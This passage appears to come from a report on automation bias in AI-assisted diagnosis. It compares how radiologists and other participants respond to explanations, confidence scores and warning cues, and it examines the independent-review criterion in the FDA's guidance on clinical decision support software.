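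Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of those that came as a bare answer. The reasoning did not noticeably help them reject errors. It also didn't make the errors more persuasive, which is some evidence against the fear that a wrong diagnosis is more dangerous when it comes with a reasoned argument.

Most of the reasoning's advantage over the bare answer probably came from the cases that GPT-4 got right. The instruction to reason step by step changed the diagnoses as well as their presentation. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with the instruction and 15 without it, and one extra correct case could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage.

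Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning as with the bare answer, and 2.8 times as high as with the list, but this adjustment does not ensure that the formats are compared on equally hard cases. Second, they restricted the analysis to cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare answer and 77.6% without an LLM. The reasoning no longer had a significant benefit.

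The second comparison is fairer, but those percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases. Accuracy was so high in all three assisted groups that GPT-4 was probably right in all eight. If so, the study does not show how radiologists respond to the same wrong diagnosis in different formats.

This also makes the result for the list harder to interpret. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the bare answer and four with the reasoning. Some of the extra errors may have been diagnoses that many radiologists would have given anyway, and the 63.3% and 80.0% figures include those mistakes. Length probably doesn't explain the result, because the list was only about 20 words longer than the reasoning.

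Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. They cite research in which people underestimated how much was missing from fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. This would be an example of the third mechanism above. The explanation fits less well with how often radiologists chose the first item, since the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases. Radiologists may also take the ranking itself as a sign of confidence.

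Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses about as often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was correct (90.8%). Experienced radiologists may have recognised the disease on the scan and paid little attention to the text. That would be harmless in these cases, but it means their agreement with a diagnosis is not evidence that they checked the reasons for it.

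### Other experiments on explanations

In a 2024 study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The advice came with either a local explanation, which highlights an area of the X-ray, or a global one, which shows similar images from earlier cases. DOTmed, a trade publication, reports the physicians' accuracy.

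| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Highlighting raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong. On these figures, highlighting would be the better choice overall unless the AI was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, said that physicians tended to trust a diagnosis more quickly when it came with a local explanation, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Both columns include an explanation, so they do not show how much either kind adds to a bare answer.

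In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely an LLM's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants were recruited online and lacked the specialist knowledge that might help a clinician recognize padding. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, reasoning three times as long as the bare answer did not make radiologists follow more wrong diagnoses, which suggests that the effect may be weaker in experts. However, the first study measured confidence and the second measured whether radiologists followed the diagnoses, and a doctor can feel more confident in an answer without changing their own.

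*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared explanations with a stated probability in an experiment with visual puzzles. Participants who saw an LLM's explanation agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw a probability instead agreed with 75.8% of the right answers and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones. Participants without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the groups with AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no clear difference among them.

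With the probability, people caught more than twice as many errors as with the explanation, but they did no better overall because they also rejected more correct answers. At these rates, the explanation would lead to more correct decisions than the probability if the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. A hospital might still prefer the probability if accepting errors did more harm than rejecting good advice.

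### Displays meant to expose errors

Changing a model's wording can make uncertainty visible. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (2026) compared GPT-5's answers with four European guidelines on bowel endoscopy. The answers followed the guidelines closely regardless of the strength of a recommendation or the quality of its evidence. "Certainty inflation" is the paper's term for wording that makes a recommendation sound firmer than the evidence warrants. When the researchers told GPT-5 to match its wording to the strength of each recommendation and the quality of its evidence, the match improved. They call this a proof of concept, and it concerns the text rather than what doctors do after reading it.

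Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations so that the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, and their lay participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This can help only if the model's internal confidence differs between right and wrong answers.

Another approach is to put a warning beside the advice. A June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without such cues. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The cues showed ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and gave each recommendation a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating, averaged from the ratings of three LLMs from different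 families.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the three with flawed advice would be about 15 points. But green lights may have produced some of the benefit by persuading physicians to accept good advice. The trial tested both cues together, so its results don't separate their effects.

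The traffic light gave physicians new evidence about whether each recommendation was right, as well as changing the presentation. Its usefulness in practice depends on how well the three rating models detect errors. They may easily detect an error that a person planted, but the light could be green for an error that ChatGPT made by itself if the other models would make it too. The trial is encouraging evidence that physicians respond to a good warning, but developers still need to show that their warnings are good on naturally occurring errors.

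Another option is to show how often the model was right in similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 272 non-clinicians recruited through the research website Prolific. Participants used details such as age, education and working hours to guess whether each of 40 people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and learned after each guess whether they were right. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and its confidence signals were suitably low in four of those but misleadingly high in the other four.

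The researchers produced the similar-case figure by training a simple second model on the first model's successes and failures. The second model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and participants saw how accurate the AI was for the relevant group. The table's last two columns compare the odds that participants followed an error with the odds in the group that saw only the AI's answer, adjusted for age and practice score.

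| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following an error with high confidence | Odds of following an error with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| AI's answer | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy in similar cases | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

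Copying every AI answer would have given a score of 80%, and only the groups with a case-specific signal scored more than that on average. Overall accuracy doesn't help people decide which answers to reject, because it is the same for every case. The case-specific signals gave participants a reason to reject some answers, but also made them more likely to accept errors that came with high confidence.

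Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, apply what is evidently the same experiment to physicians. They describe accuracy in similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the 2025 figures, however, showing this accuracy nearly doubled the odds of following such errors compared with showing the AI's answer alone. It did less harm than showing the confidence score, but this difference was not statistically significant.

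A clinical version would have too few similar cases. If a model had been right in 8 of 10 earlier patients like the current one, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. For a rare disease, there might be no earlier patients. Someone would also have to decide what makes two patients similar, and a doctor who saw the wrong comparison group could be falsely reassured.

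Future trials could also measure the effect of a display more precisely. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which included a diagnosis task, recorded each user's decision before and after they saw the AI's answer. It counted over-reliance only when the user first disagreed with a wrong answer and then switched to it. Unlike Spitzer and colleagues' figures for accepted errors, this measure excludes mistakes that the user would have made anyway.

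### The FDA's independent-review criterion

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, partly on the assumption that clinicians can check its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January, and the FDA still listed it as final in September.

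The FDA can regulate decision-support software as a device unless it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions rather than a patient's. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

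The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods.

The evidence on displays suggests that some of these kinds of information are more useful than others. Results from clinical studies resemble the overall accuracy figure that did not help Behzad and colleagues' participants. A note that a particular patient's kidney function data are missing is closer to a case-specific warning, which has stronger evidence behind it. Neither experiment tested the FDA's recommendations directly.

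An explanation also does not necessarily let a clinician check a recommendation. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) argue in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that two common techniques, saliency maps and Shapley values, do not allow physicians to verify the result. Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that influenced the output, and Shapley values estimate how much each input contributed to it.

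An LLM can write reasons that are easier to check, but they may not be the reasons that determined its answer. A clinician who only wants to know whether the diagnosis is sound can still compare the stated findings with the chart and judge whether they support it. The mismatch matters more if the recommendation came from something the explanation leaves out, such as a mistaken diagnosis in an old referral letter.

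The FDA does warn in the guidance that automation bias may lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared, and that urgency makes both more likely. For this reason, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. The FDA gives software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as an example of software that remains a device. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not resolved when a decision counts as time-critical.

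Lack of time is only part of the problem. The AI-trained doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each written case, but those who received some flawed recommendations did worse than the rest. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, which had no time limit, radiologists followed about three in ten of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses even in the two better formats. That software would be a device anyway because it analysed scans, but the result is relevant to the assumption behind the exemption because radiologists who could read GPT-4's reasoning rejected no more of its errors than those who saw little or none.

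Sánchez hypothesizes that a diagnosis written in prose is harder to check than a spot marked on an image. A clinician can check the mark quickly by looking at the spot, whereas checking the diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it. If that is right, the exemption looks harder to justify, because the law can exempt written advice on the ground that clinicians can review it, while regulating many image tools whose output is easier to review. However, images carry other risks that may justify regulation, and nobody has directly compared how well clinicians check the two kinds of output.

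The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, and the guidance says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A useful test would include recommendations known to be wrong and compare how often clinicians reject them with and without the explanation. Asking clinicians whether the explanation is helpful would not be enough, because Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful even though they followed wrong diagnoses much more often with some formats than with others.
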